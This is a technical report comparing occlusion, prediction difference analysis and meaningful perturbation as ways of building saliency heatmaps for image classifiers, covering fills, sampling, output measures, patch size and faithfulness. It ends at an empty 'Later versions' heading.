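# Occlusion, prediction difference analysis and meaningful perturbation compared: how deletion and sampling shape a heatmap

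## What is a perturbation heatmap, and what choices go into one?

A perturbation heatmap scores each part of an image by its effect on a classifier's output. To make one, a researcher deletes part of the image, runs the classifier on what remains, records how much the output changes, and repeats this for other parts. These maps are also called saliency maps, relevance maps or attribution maps.

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one number for each class it has learned. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) worked with a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes. The network's last layer, a softmax, turns raw scores into 1,000 probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer, even if it is wrong. In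 the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a similar network gives a photograph of an octopus on the sea floor a 70 per cent probability of being an eel.

A heatmap is meant to show which part of the picture produced the 70 per cent, which nobody can tell from the number alone. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, state the aim as finding the regions of an image that the classifier uses to produce its output. This is a local explanation as Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) use the term in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, meaning that it concerns one image and one output rather than the classifier's behaviour in general. It explains the classifier's output rather than the scene, so a good heatmap for "eel" marks whatever raised the eel probability, which may be only part of the octopus or something else in the image.

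*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" and finds no consensus on which question a heatmap should answer. The dog's fur and four legs may matter a great deal for the first question but hardly at all for the second.

### Four choices

The experiment behind a single score fits in one line. Let $x$ be the image, $r$ the fill (the content that replaces deleted pixels), and $m$ the mask, an array with a 1 for every pixel kept and a 0 for every pixel deleted. With $f_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the effect of the deletion is

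$$f_c(x) - f_c\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If a deletion takes the probability of "husky" from 0.9 to 0.3, the deleted region scores 0.6. A negative result means that the region was holding the probability down. To turn this line into a heatmap, somebody has to settle four things.

One choice is the deletion operator, the rule that supplies $r$. A network needs a value at every pixel, so a pixel cannot simply be left out. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) consider the alternatives. One could mark a feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow, or retrain the classifier without it, which is impractical for thousands of pixels. The remaining option is to simulate the feature's absence by replacing it with another value, but no replacement is guaranteed to be neutral. In *On the Disagreement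 in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) study a network that detects floods in radar images. They point out that the darkest value in such an image, a common default fill, is also roughly how water appears, so "deleting" a field with it makes the field look like water.

The sampling scheme determines which regions to delete, in what combinations and how often. If an image is divided into a grid of 16 squares, there are 16 ways to delete one square, but 65,536 ways to choose a set of them. For a grid of 28 by 28, the number of sets has more than 230 digits. Every method therefore tries only a tiny share of the possible deletions, and which ones it tries affects the heatmap. For example, if either of two visible wheels is enough for the class "car", deleting one wheel at a time changes nothing, and both wheels look irrelevant.

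Another choice is how to measure the change in output. The formula above subtracts probabilities, but Zintgraf and colleagues compare log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and the two can rank regions differently. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are equal differences in probability, but in log odds to base 2 they are about 3.5 and 0.5. It also matters where in the network one reads the output. For a photograph of an elephant, Zintgraf and colleagues found that the maps for three elephant subspecies looked much alike when they used the scores just before the softmax. After the softmax, where a gain for one class is a loss for the others, the maps differed and showed that the ears decided between the subspecies. The choice between the two readings is close to the choice between asking "Why husky?" and asking "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?".

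The last choice is how to combine the measured changes into one map. A method can assign each score to the centre of the deleted patch and interpolate between centres. It can also assign the score to every pixel in the patch and average the scores where patches overlap. Some methods don't need this step because they use the mask itself as the map.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, use a similar scheme to sort 26 explanation methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The third choice covers both the sampling scheme and the rule for combining, which this report treats separately. They also point out that the choices are independent, so any fill can go with any summary, and they built more than 60 new methods by mixing them.

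The three methods compared here fill the four slots as follows.

| Method | Deletion operator | Sampling scheme | Measure of output change | Combination into a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus) | Grey square | One square at a time, moved across the whole image | Probability of the correct class | The value at each position of the square |
| Prediction difference analysis (Zintgraf and colleagues) | Patches sampled to fit the surrounding pixels | One patch at a time, in overlapping positions, with ten samples for each | Difference in log odds | Average over all patches that contain the pixel |
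| Meaningful perturbation (Fong and Vedaldi) | Blur by default; a constant colour or noise as alternatives | A search by gradient descent for one small mask over the whole image | Probability of the target class, which the search drives down | The mask that the search finds |

Covert and colleagues describe occlusion as replacing pixels with zeros, while Zeiler and Fergus describe covering them with a grey square. The descriptions largely agree because Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average training image from every input, so a zero then represents the average colour, which is close to grey.

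No two rows agree in more than one column, and the choices have a large effect on the heatmap. Schlegel and Hänsch kept one flood-detection network fixed and varied only the shape of the deleted patches and the fill. Some of the resulting maps contradicted each other, with the same region counting for the prediction under one setting and against it under another. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) examined the parts of the procedure separately and found that each had a significant effect. The way the image is cut into pieces mattered noticeably more than the formula that turns output changes into scores.

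### What makes a heatmap good

People praise heatmaps for several different virtues, and the words for them slide into one another.

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the classifier's output depends on. Writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For images, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, define a faithful map more precisely as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. A map can therefore fail by omitting an influential region or by marking a part of the image that the classifier does not use, which is called a spurious area.

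A shortcut is a feature that the classifier does use, although it only happens to accompany the class. Researchers often call shortcuts "spurious correlations", which makes them easy to confuse with spurious areas. The two can look exactly alike on a heatmap, as a bright patch somewhere off the object. The map is wrong if the patch is a spurious area, but if it is a shortcut, the map correctly shows a fault in the classifier.

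Concentration is how much of a heatmap's weight falls in a small area around the region of interest, which is whatever a person considers relevant, usually the labelled object or, in a medical scan, the lesion. One can measure it with just the map and a hand-drawn box, without running the classifier again. Interpretability is how easily a person can draw a correct conclusion about the classifier from the map. The conclusion must be correct because a tidy map can be easy to read and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

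The best-known example of these virtues occurring separately comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like. It therefore classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. They explained this mistake with LIME, their own perturbation method, which deletes random sets of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the results. The explanation highlighted the snow.

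This map is faithful to the classifier, although it looks broken to someone who expects it to show what makes a wolf a wolf, because it puts almost no weight on the animal. A map with a bright spot on the dog's face would have been concentrated and plausible but false. The map also helped students see what the classifier relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not all of it.

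The husky classifier was bad by design, but a neat map can also differ from a faithful one when the classifier is an ordinary one. Poolpol and colleagues compared several heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. All of the methods used the network's gradients or attention weights rather than perturbation. In the malignant case they display, every class-specific map marked the lesion, and the map from a method called Grad-CAM was more diffuse than the others. Yet over the whole test set Grad-CAM shared the best deletion score, which is the area under the curve of the class probability as patches are removed, highest-scored first. Lower is better, and Grad-CAM scored 0.336, against 0.417 for the closely related HiResCAM and 0.512 for a random order. Comparing one scan with an average provides little evidence about diffuse maps in general, but someone who chose a method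 by how neatly it marked this lesion would have chosen the wrong one.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of networks trained to ignore shortcuts, found that faithfulness could not be inferred from how plausible the maps were or how well the networks resisted the shortcut. Conversely, a high faithfulness score on a deletion test would not establish that a network relied on the intended evidence.

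### The claim under test

In a revised version of *Explainable Deep Learning*, a survey for newcomers to the field, Xie, Ras and colleagues (2020) favor meaningful perturbation over the earlier perturbation methods. They write that, unlike those methods, it keeps the amount of perturbation to a minimum and information "is never entirely removed from the image". They say this makes the heatmap more concentrated around the region of interest, with far fewer spurious areas, and so easier for a practitioner to interpret.

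They offer no measurements for any of this. It is also unclear whether "the other methods" includes prediction difference analysis, since at that point the survey has described occlusion and a related method for text but not yet prediction difference analysis. Their explanation combines two reasons that belong to different choices. Whether some information survives depends on the deletion operator, while the size of the perturbation depends on the search for the mask, in which Fong and Vedaldi explicitly penalize the deleted area.

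Xie and colleagues also blur these choices in their account of prediction difference analysis. They describe its conditional sampling as a way to determine which regions to perturb, but in the original method a sliding window visits every region and conditional sampling only supplies the fill. Zintgraf and colleagues report, from example pictures, that this fill makes their maps "concentrate more around the object" than maps made with patches taken from other images. They attribute the improvement to a fill that fits its surroundings. Xie and colleagues credit meaningful perturbation with the same advantage, but they attribute it to a deletion that is partial and small.

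Taken apart, the survey's sentence contains five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Meaningful perturbation never removes information entirely, whereas the other methods do. The definitions are enough to check this. With a constant or noise fill, Fong and Vedaldi replace a pixel completely wherever the mask is 0, so the claim can hold at most for blur and for masks that stay above 0.
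2. Its heatmaps are more concentrated around the region of interest. Labelled boxes or outlines can test this.
3. Its heatmaps have fewer spurious areas. Boxes cannot test this, since a mark outside the box may be a shortcut; somebody has to find out independently what the classifier uses.
4. People interpret its heatmaps more easily. Only experiments with people can show it, and they must ask whether the readers were right about the classifier as well as whether they found the map clear.
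5. Partial removal is the cause of the other advantages. To test this, one would have to change the fill while keeping the search for the mask, and then change the search while keeping the fill.

Comparing finished heatmaps from occlusion and meaningful perturbation cannot establish which choice caused a difference between them, however large, because the two methods differ in everything except how they measure the change in output. For example, meaningful perturbation penalises deleted area, which would favour compact maps even if the fill were plain grey.

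## How does occlusion make a heatmap?

Occlusion is the oldest and simplest of the three methods. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it to test whether their ImageNet network recognised the object in a photograph or inferred the class from the surroundings. A network could, for example, get most pictures of boats right by recognising water.

To make an occlusion heatmap, researchers cover part of a photograph with a grey square, run the network and record the probability of the correct class. They then move the square and repeat this until they have covered every part of the image. The heatmap shows the recorded probability at each position of the square. A low value means that the square was hiding something the network needed.

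Later versions usually plot the drop in probability instead. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image with the square centred on pixel $i$, the score of that pixel is

$$a_i = f_c(x) - f_c\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

Occlusion uses the general deletion formula with a mask that is 0 inside the square and 1 everywhere else. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) give the example of a photograph of a freight car. Their network assigns "freight car" a probability of 0.832, which falls to 0.391 when a grey square hides part of the car, so the score at that position is the difference, 0.441. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which includes occlusion maps for comparison, suggests that areas with negative scores may contain evidence for a different class.

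Important regions are blue in Zeiler and Fergus's probability maps, where blue stands for a low probability. They are red in *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of how much heatmaps depend on their settings, because it plots the drop in probability instead.

### Patch size, stride and the number of runs

Two settings determine how many times the classifier has to run. The patch size $p$ is the side of the square in pixels, and the stride $s$ is the number of pixels by which the square moves between runs. In an image $d$ pixels wide, the square has

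$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

positions along each side, where the brackets mean rounding down. Agarwal and Nguyen use a 224-pixel image, a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3. That gives 195/3 + 1 = 66 positions a side and 66 × 66 = 4,356 classifier runs, plus one for the untouched image. They chose this stride because moving the square one pixel at a time would be far too slow. The table shows what other strides would cost with the same image and patch.

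| Stride | Positions a side | Classifier runs | Squares that cover a pixel well inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 38,416 | 841 |
| 3 | 66 | 4,356 | 81 to 100 |
| 15 | 14 | 196 | 1 to 4 |
| 29 | 7 | 49 | 1 |

If the stride is smaller than the patch, neighbouring squares overlap. At a stride of 3 they share 26 of their 29 columns, so their scores tend to be similar and the map changes gradually. At a stride of 29 they don't overlap, and the map consists of 49 blocks. A small object that lies across the border between two blocks is then never completely hidden, and a strip 21 pixels wide along two edges of the image is never covered. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of brain recordings, moving 50-sample windows 25 samples at a time also made the transitions between windows less abrupt.

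Agarwal and Nguyen enlarge the 66 × 66 grid of scores to the size of the photograph by bilinear upsampling, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest scores. The resulting map has 50,176 pixels but is based on only 4,356 measurements, so it looks more detailed than it is. Upsampling also shifts the scores slightly outwards. The centre of a 29-pixel square cannot come closer than 14 pixels to the edge of the image, but stretching the grid over the whole photograph moves the outermost scores to the edge. *Grad-CAM* avoids this shift in its maps by first adding a border of zeros around the image, so that the square can be centred on every pixel.

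Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, instead give each pixel the average drop of all the squares that cover it. They also divide each drop by the area of the square, which changes the scale of the map but not its pattern. Two occlusion programs can therefore produce different maps from the same classifier runs.

### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus show results for three test photographs, the first of a pomeranian (a small dog) with a tennis ball. One map shows that the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face. A second map shows the network's top label at each position of the square. The label is "pomeranian" at most positions, but it changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible.

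The probability map shows how much each region matters, but the label map cannot. If covering the dog's ear lowered "pomeranian" from 0.9 to 0.5, the label would stay the same and the label map would show nothing there. If "pomeranian" were at 0.41 and "tennis ball" at 0.40, a tiny change could flip the label, and the label map would make an unimportant region look decisive.

The label map adds the name of the class that the network predicts when part of the image is covered. The probability map for "pomeranian" dips at the face, but it doesn't show that the network predicts "tennis ball" when the face is covered. The name can also point to a fault by showing how strange a mistake is, which a low probability for the correct class would not show on its own. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) presents both kinds of map and notes that the network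 confuses an Afghan hound with "ice lolly", a mistake that calls for further investigation.

The second photograph shows a car with text on it. Zeiler and Fergus also looked at the network's feature maps. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that record how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. They took the fifth layer, the last one that keeps track of position, and picked the feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They then added up the activity in that map for each position of the grey square. The text on the car drove the activity in this map, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel.

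The third photograph, which shows several objects, has a similar mismatch. The strongest feature responds to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class falls when the square covers the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the most active one need not have the most influence on the answer. This is a good reason to measure the output to find what it depends on, since a map of the strongest feature would have highlighted the text and the faces.

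From these examples, Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network is "highly sensitive to local structure in the image" and does not rely only on the broad scene. The photographs show that the network sometimes responds to the object itself, but three pictures are too few to show how often. Zeiler and Fergus do not give the size of the square or the stride, and they call the drops significant without giving numbers. To measure the effect, one would need to compare the drops on the objects with the drops elsewhere in a large sample of photographs with outlined objects.

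Their paper contains one small occlusion experiment with numbers, although it produces no heatmap. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and checked whether the features inside the network changed in the same direction for all five dogs. On their measure, where lower means more consistent, layer 5 scored 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed patches. In layer 7, nearer the output, the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 0.068 or 0.069 for the facial parts and 0.073 for random patches. The layer 5 result suggests that the network treats one dog's eye much like another's, but the evidence is weak because the experiment used only five dogs.

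### Patches that are too large or too small

Bansal and colleagues demonstrated the effect of patch size with two artificial images of a tennis ball on an empty background 224 pixels wide. The ball was 19 pixels across in one image and 84 in the other. They made occlusion maps of both with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels, all with a stride of 3.

For the small ball, the marked area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. A pixel's score depends on everything under the square centred on it, so a pixel of empty background gets a high score if its square reaches the ball. With a stride of 1, a square of side $p$ would touch a 19-pixel ball at up to $p + 18$ positions in each direction, which is 23 positions for the smallest patch and 71 for the largest. This blur is caused by the patch, not the classifier. The averaging that Li and colleagues use would spread it further,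 because each pixel's score would also include the scores of squares centred some distance away.

For the large ball, the maps were blank at patch sizes of 5, 17 and 29 pixels. Even the 29-pixel patch hides only about 15 per cent of the ball, and the network could still recognise it from the rest. The same thing happened with real photographs of very large objects, such as a white fence, where even a 53-pixel patch hardly changed the probability. The network may therefore be using an object even when the map is blank, because no single square hides enough of it to matter. This can also happen when another part of the image provides the same evidence.

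Apart from blurring the map, a large patch can hide several features at once, so the user can't tell from the drop which of them mattered. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review, raises this problem for tissue images and adds that small patches can amplify noise and give unstable scores. The best patch size depends on the size of the decisive evidence, which the user usually hopes to learn from the map.

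Bansal and colleagues tested how much patch size matters by making maps for 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They compared the map from a 29-pixel patch with those from the other four sizes, using a similarity index on which identical maps score 1. The average score was 0.62 for GoogLeNet and 0.82 for ResNet-50, both standard networks.

They then changed a 53-pixel patch by a single pixel, to 52 or 54. The maps stayed very similar, at 0.92 and 0.96, but their accuracy in locating objects was less stable, so two maps that look the same to a reader can score differently. They measured this accuracy by drawing a box around the highlighted area and comparing it with the labelled object. The average error was 0.35 for GoogLeNet and 0.46 for ResNet-50, and the one-pixel changes made the error for a typical photograph vary with a standard deviation of 0.09 and 0.12, respectively.

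People often choose the patch size by eye. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* shows maps for "tiger cat" with six patch sizes from 10 to 90 pixels. It recommends 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth, based on how the maps look rather than how faithful they are.

As images get larger, small patches soon require too many model runs to be practical. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) count $1 + (L/w)^2$ runs for an image of side $L$ and non-overlapping squares of side $w$. An image 224 pixels a side needs only 65 runs with 28-pixel squares. An image 8,192 pixels a side, which is still small for a microscope slide, needs more than a million with 8-pixel squares.

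The alternative is to keep the number of runs fixed and let the squares grow with the image. Danese and colleagues tested this on artificial scenes, each containing one checkerboard target, 16 to 256 pixels wide, that the network had learned to detect. They gave occlusion about as many runs as their own search method needed, roughly 200 per image. The highest-scored pixel lay on the target about 47 per cent of the time in scenes 512 pixels wide, but less than 1 per cent of the time in scenes 8,192 pixels wide.

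That collapse is partly due to the test. With 200 runs and no overlap, each square in the largest scenes is almost 600 pixels wide, and all its pixels share one score. Even if occlusion finds the right square, a pixel picked at random from it will usually miss the target. But a user would have the same difficulty locating the evidence within the square.

### Early variants

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) changed both the square and the measured quantity in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, to find out how much of an image a single unit inside a network responds to. They moved a patch of only 11 × 11 pixels with random content across each image with a stride of 3, which took about 5,000 runs per image. They recorded the change in the unit's activation instead of a class probability. For each unit, they made these maps for the images that activated it most, aligned the maps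 at their points of strongest response, and averaged them.

The result is an estimate of the area that the unit actually uses. The network's design allows units in the last layer before it combines information from the whole image to use an area 195 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues measured an average width of only 72 pixels in a network trained to recognise scenes. Small patches suited their search for the limits of a local response. A class probability, however, may barely change when such a small part of an object is hidden.

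Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that random pixel values make the patch itself less likely to look like a feature. Convolutional networks respond strongly to edges, and a square of one colour adds new edges and a new uniform surface to the picture. In experiments with their own software, Grün and colleagues found that the colour of the square affected which regions appeared important, so they let the user choose between a colour and random values. Users can also set the patch's height and width separately, which allows rectangular patches, and the stride in each direction.

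## How does prediction difference analysis make a heatmap?

Occlusion puts the same grey square in every gap, so its scores depend partly on how the classifier reacts to grey. Prediction difference analysis tries several fills in each gap and averages the results. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced the idea in 2008 for classifiers in general. They asked what a classifier would predict if it did not know the value of one feature. Their answer was to try every value the feature could take and average the predictions, giving more weight to likelier values:

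$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, v)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ stands for all the features except feature $i$, and $v$ runs over the possible values of feature $i$. Suppose a classifier predicts a risk of 0.8 for a patient with high blood pressure, and would predict 0.3 if the same patient's blood pressure were normal. If a quarter of otherwise similar patients have high blood pressure, the prediction without that feature is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. The difference between 0.8 and 0.425 measures how much the feature mattered.

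The weights $p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})$ are hard to estimate because they depend on all the other features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko replaced them with $p(v)$, the overall frequency of each value, which is called marginal sampling and ignores the rest of the image. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an early version of their 2017 paper, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling objected that a red pixel is very unlikely to appear in a clear blue sky, even if red is common elsewhere. They also doubted that a network would react to the loss of a single pixel. Their version therefore deletes whole patches and uses conditional sampling, which draws replacement values that fit the surrounding pixels.

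### From patches to pixels

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Choose a patch of $k \times k$ pixels and a larger patch of $l \times l$ pixels around it. With the usual settings of $k = 10$ and $l = 14$, this leaves a border two pixels wide.
2. Draw a fill for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the colours in the border.
3. Put the fill into the image and run the classifier. Do this for ten different fills and average the ten probabilities.
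4. Compare the average with the probability for the original image, and credit the difference to every pixel in the inner patch.
5. Move the patch by one pixel and start again. After the last position, give each pixel the average of the differences from all the patches that contained it.

The distribution in step 2 treats a 14 × 14 colour patch as 588 numbers. In the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated the average of each number, and how each pair of numbers varies together, from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. The border supplies 288 of the numbers and the model draws the other 300. If $b$ is the border and $w$ the inner patch, the fills have

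$$\text{mean } \mu_w + \Sigma_{wb}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(x_b - \mu_b), \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{ww} - \Sigma_{wb}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{bw}$$

The mean depends on the border colours $x_b$, so a blue border produces fills that are blue on average. The covariance does not depend on $x_b$, so the fills vary as much in a clear sky as in foliage. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) also criticises the normal distribution as a poor model of natural images. Using only a narrow border, instead of all of the remaining image, is a further simplification.

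The patch visits every position, so a blank area in the map means that deleting that area made little difference. The fill follows the colours around it, unlike ordinary noise, although Xie and colleagues describe it as "Gaussian noise". The map has both positive and negative areas because the method subtracts one output from another, as later versions of occlusion do. Xie and colleagues wrongly attribute these areas to the sampling, which they also mistake for a way of choosing regions.

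An image 224 pixels wide has 215 × 215 = 46,225 patch positions, so ten fills at each position require 462,250 classifier runs. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues tested three standard networks of the time and needed an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. The 2016 version used 20 fills per patch and took between half an hour and five hours. They later halved the number of fills because using more made no significant difference.

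*Efficient Image Evidence Analysis* still counts using only ten fills as a source of error. This error should be smaller in the finished map than in the score of one patch, because a pixel well inside the image lies in 100 patches, so its score uses 1,000 fills. More fills would not help if the normal distribution produces the wrong kind of fill.

### Weight of evidence

Step 4 compares log odds. A probability of 0.99, for example, means odds of 99 to 1. The weight of evidence of a patch $w$ is

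$$\mathrm{WE}_w = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

A patch scores one bit if deleting it halves the odds of the network's answer. Suppose the network gives its answer a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If deleting one patch lowers the probability to 0.90, the odds fall to 9, a factor of 11, and the patch scores 3.46 bits. If deleting another patch lowers it to 0.60, the odds fall to 1.5, a factor of 66, and that patch scores 6.04 bits.

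In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) prefer the difference in log probability. They show that, with suitably drawn fills, this measure gives two features that do not interact a joint effect of zero, while differences in probability or log odds do not. The table applies all three measures to the same two deletions.

| Measure | Fall from 0.99 to 0.90 | Fall from 0.99 to 0.60 | Second score divided by first |
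|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.39 | 4.3 |
| Log probability (base 2) | 0.14 | 0.72 | 5.3 |
| Log odds (base 2) | 3.46 | 6.04 | 1.7 |

The two patches rank in the same order on every measure, because both deletions start from the same probability and all three measures grow as the probability falls. The contrast between the patches is weakest in log odds, so a patch with a modest effect looks more important in a weight-of-evidence map than in a map of raw drops.

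Averaging over overlapping patches can also change the order of the pixels. Suppose two patches cover pixel A, and deleting one lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.60 while deleting the other doesn't change it. Two other patches cover pixel B, and deleting either lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.85. Pixel A has the larger average drop in probability, 0.195 against 0.14, but pixel B has the larger average weight of evidence, 4.1 bits against 3.0.

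A probability of exactly 1 would make the odds infinite. To prevent this, Zintgraf and colleagues replace each probability $p$ with $(pN + 1)/(N + K)$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $K$ the number of classes. With 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes about 0.9992. The correction also shrinks differences between probabilities that are very close to 1.

### Evidence for and against a class

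A patch has a negative weight of evidence if the class becomes more probable without it. Zintgraf and colleagues colour positive areas red and negative areas blue. In their map for a photograph that GoogLeNet classifies as a cockatoo, the bird's face is red and parts of its body are blue.

After the softmax, the probability of "cockatoo" can rise just because a rival class loses support, so the body can get a negative weight for "cockatoo" without looking unlike a cockatoo's to the network. Suppose the network gives "cockatoo" 0.60, "white wolf" 0.30 and everything else 0.10. If deleting a patch halves the support for "white wolf" and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.85 and the probability of "cockatoo" rises to 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. The patch then gets a weight of −0.68 bits for "cockatoo", although deleting it left the network's raw score for that class unchanged.

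Zintgraf and colleagues think something like this happened in the photograph, because the network gave "white wolf" the second-highest probability. Two more maps could test this explanation. The body should be red in a map for "white wolf" and close to neutral in a map made from the raw cockatoo score before the softmax.

The signs also depend on the network. In the 2016 version, the head of a photographed penguin counted as evidence for the class in VGG and against it in AlexNet, although both networks classified the image correctly. The signs become hard to interpret with very small patches, which is one reason Zintgraf and colleagues chose patches of 10 pixels. They judged this size by eye, as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

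### A patch of plain sky

In a photograph of an airliner in a clear sky, marginal sampling might replace a patch of sky far from the plane with leaves, brickwork or part of a face, because Zintgraf and colleagues take the fills from the same position in other photographs. If "airliner" then becomes less probable, the cause may be the added face rather than the missing sky. Conditional sampling fills the patch with more blue, so the picture hardly changes and the patch scores close to zero.

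In the maps for an ostrich and a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, while conditional sampling did not. The two examples show that the fill changes the map, but not which map is more faithful, because nobody knew independently what the network used.

With conditional sampling, a patch gets a high score only if the classifier responds to it and it is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a predictable patch is redundant. In their 2016 experiment with single-pixel deletions, the pixels with the highest scores traced the outlines of objects. That fits the second condition, since colours are hardest to predict at an edge.

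The second condition makes sense if a heatmap should show how much information the image would lose without a patch, because a predictable patch then deserves a low score. If the heatmap should show which pixels the classifier uses, the low score can be wrong. For example, if two features always have the same value and a classifier uses only the first, conditional sampling can recover either feature from the other. Both then score zero, and the heatmap misses the feature that the classifier uses, which marginal sampling would find.

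The same can happen with the sky. A network might use a blue background as evidence for "airliner", so painting the whole sky green would sharply lower the probability. But if each deleted patch is filled with more blue sky, the sky stays blank on the map. The map is then unfaithful by the definition given earlier, because it omits a region that influences the output. The imperfect fills of Zintgraf and colleagues do not always hide such a dependence, and their map for a photograph of a balloon suggests that AlexNet relied partly on the sky. A stronger generative model, such as an inpainter, would hide the dependence more thoroughly. Zintgraf and colleagues expect better models to lower the scores of predictable pixels further.

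Blücher and colleagues defend conditional sampling. In their experiments with correlated features, the scores fell towards zero as the correlation approached perfect, whereas Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, divided the credit evenly. They take the lower scores as a sign of reliability, because any remaining score must come from the model rather than from the correlation. This prevents a feature from getting credit only because it is correlated with others, but features the model uses can still be missing from the heatmap.

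Xie and colleagues raise the opposite complaint about conditional sampling in TreeSHAP, a method that computes Shapley values for decision trees. They say a feature that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Prediction difference analysis avoids this problem because it deletes one patch and keeps everything else. Deleting a patch that the classifier ignores leaves the output unchanged, so that patch scores zero.

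*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such scores, notes that marginal and conditional values agree only when features are independent of one another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph never are, so the choice always matters. In favour of marginal sampling, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) argue in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that deliberately breaking the link between a patch and its surroundings makes fills easy to obtain and allows a causal reading of the result. Conditional sampling protects better against marks caused by fills that don't suit the image, but it misses evidence that appears more than once in the image.

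### Brain scans

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of HIV patients and healthy people. The scans recorded fractional anisotropy, which tends to fall when the fine structure of brain tissue is damaged. They trained a logistic regression classifier on part of each scan, using 70 people from each group. It classified 69.3 per cent of cases correctly in cross-validation, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

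Because the scans are three-dimensional, the method deleted cubes three voxels wide inside larger cubes seven voxels wide, which took about half an hour per scan on an ordinary processor. The researchers also let the fill depend on the position in the brain, which made the maps slightly easier to interpret. Position matters more in these scans than in everyday photographs because software has aligned the scans to a common template.

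They compared the results with a plot of the classifier's weights, a common alternative in neuroscience. The weights looked noisier and were the same for every patient. But the log odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the voxels, so the weights describe exactly how the classifier uses each voxel. For such a classifier, the weight of evidence of a cube is roughly the sum of each voxel's weight times the difference between its actual and expected values. The map therefore adds useful information about where this patient's scan differs from the values expected from the surrounding tissue.

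The map's smoothness is less informative, because most voxels lie in 27 overlapping cubes, and averaging over them would smooth the map even if the classifier used scattered voxels. The published pictures also hide every voxel that scores below 15 per cent of the maximum. Zintgraf and colleagues present the maps as a demonstration and claim no medical validity for them.

### Later versions

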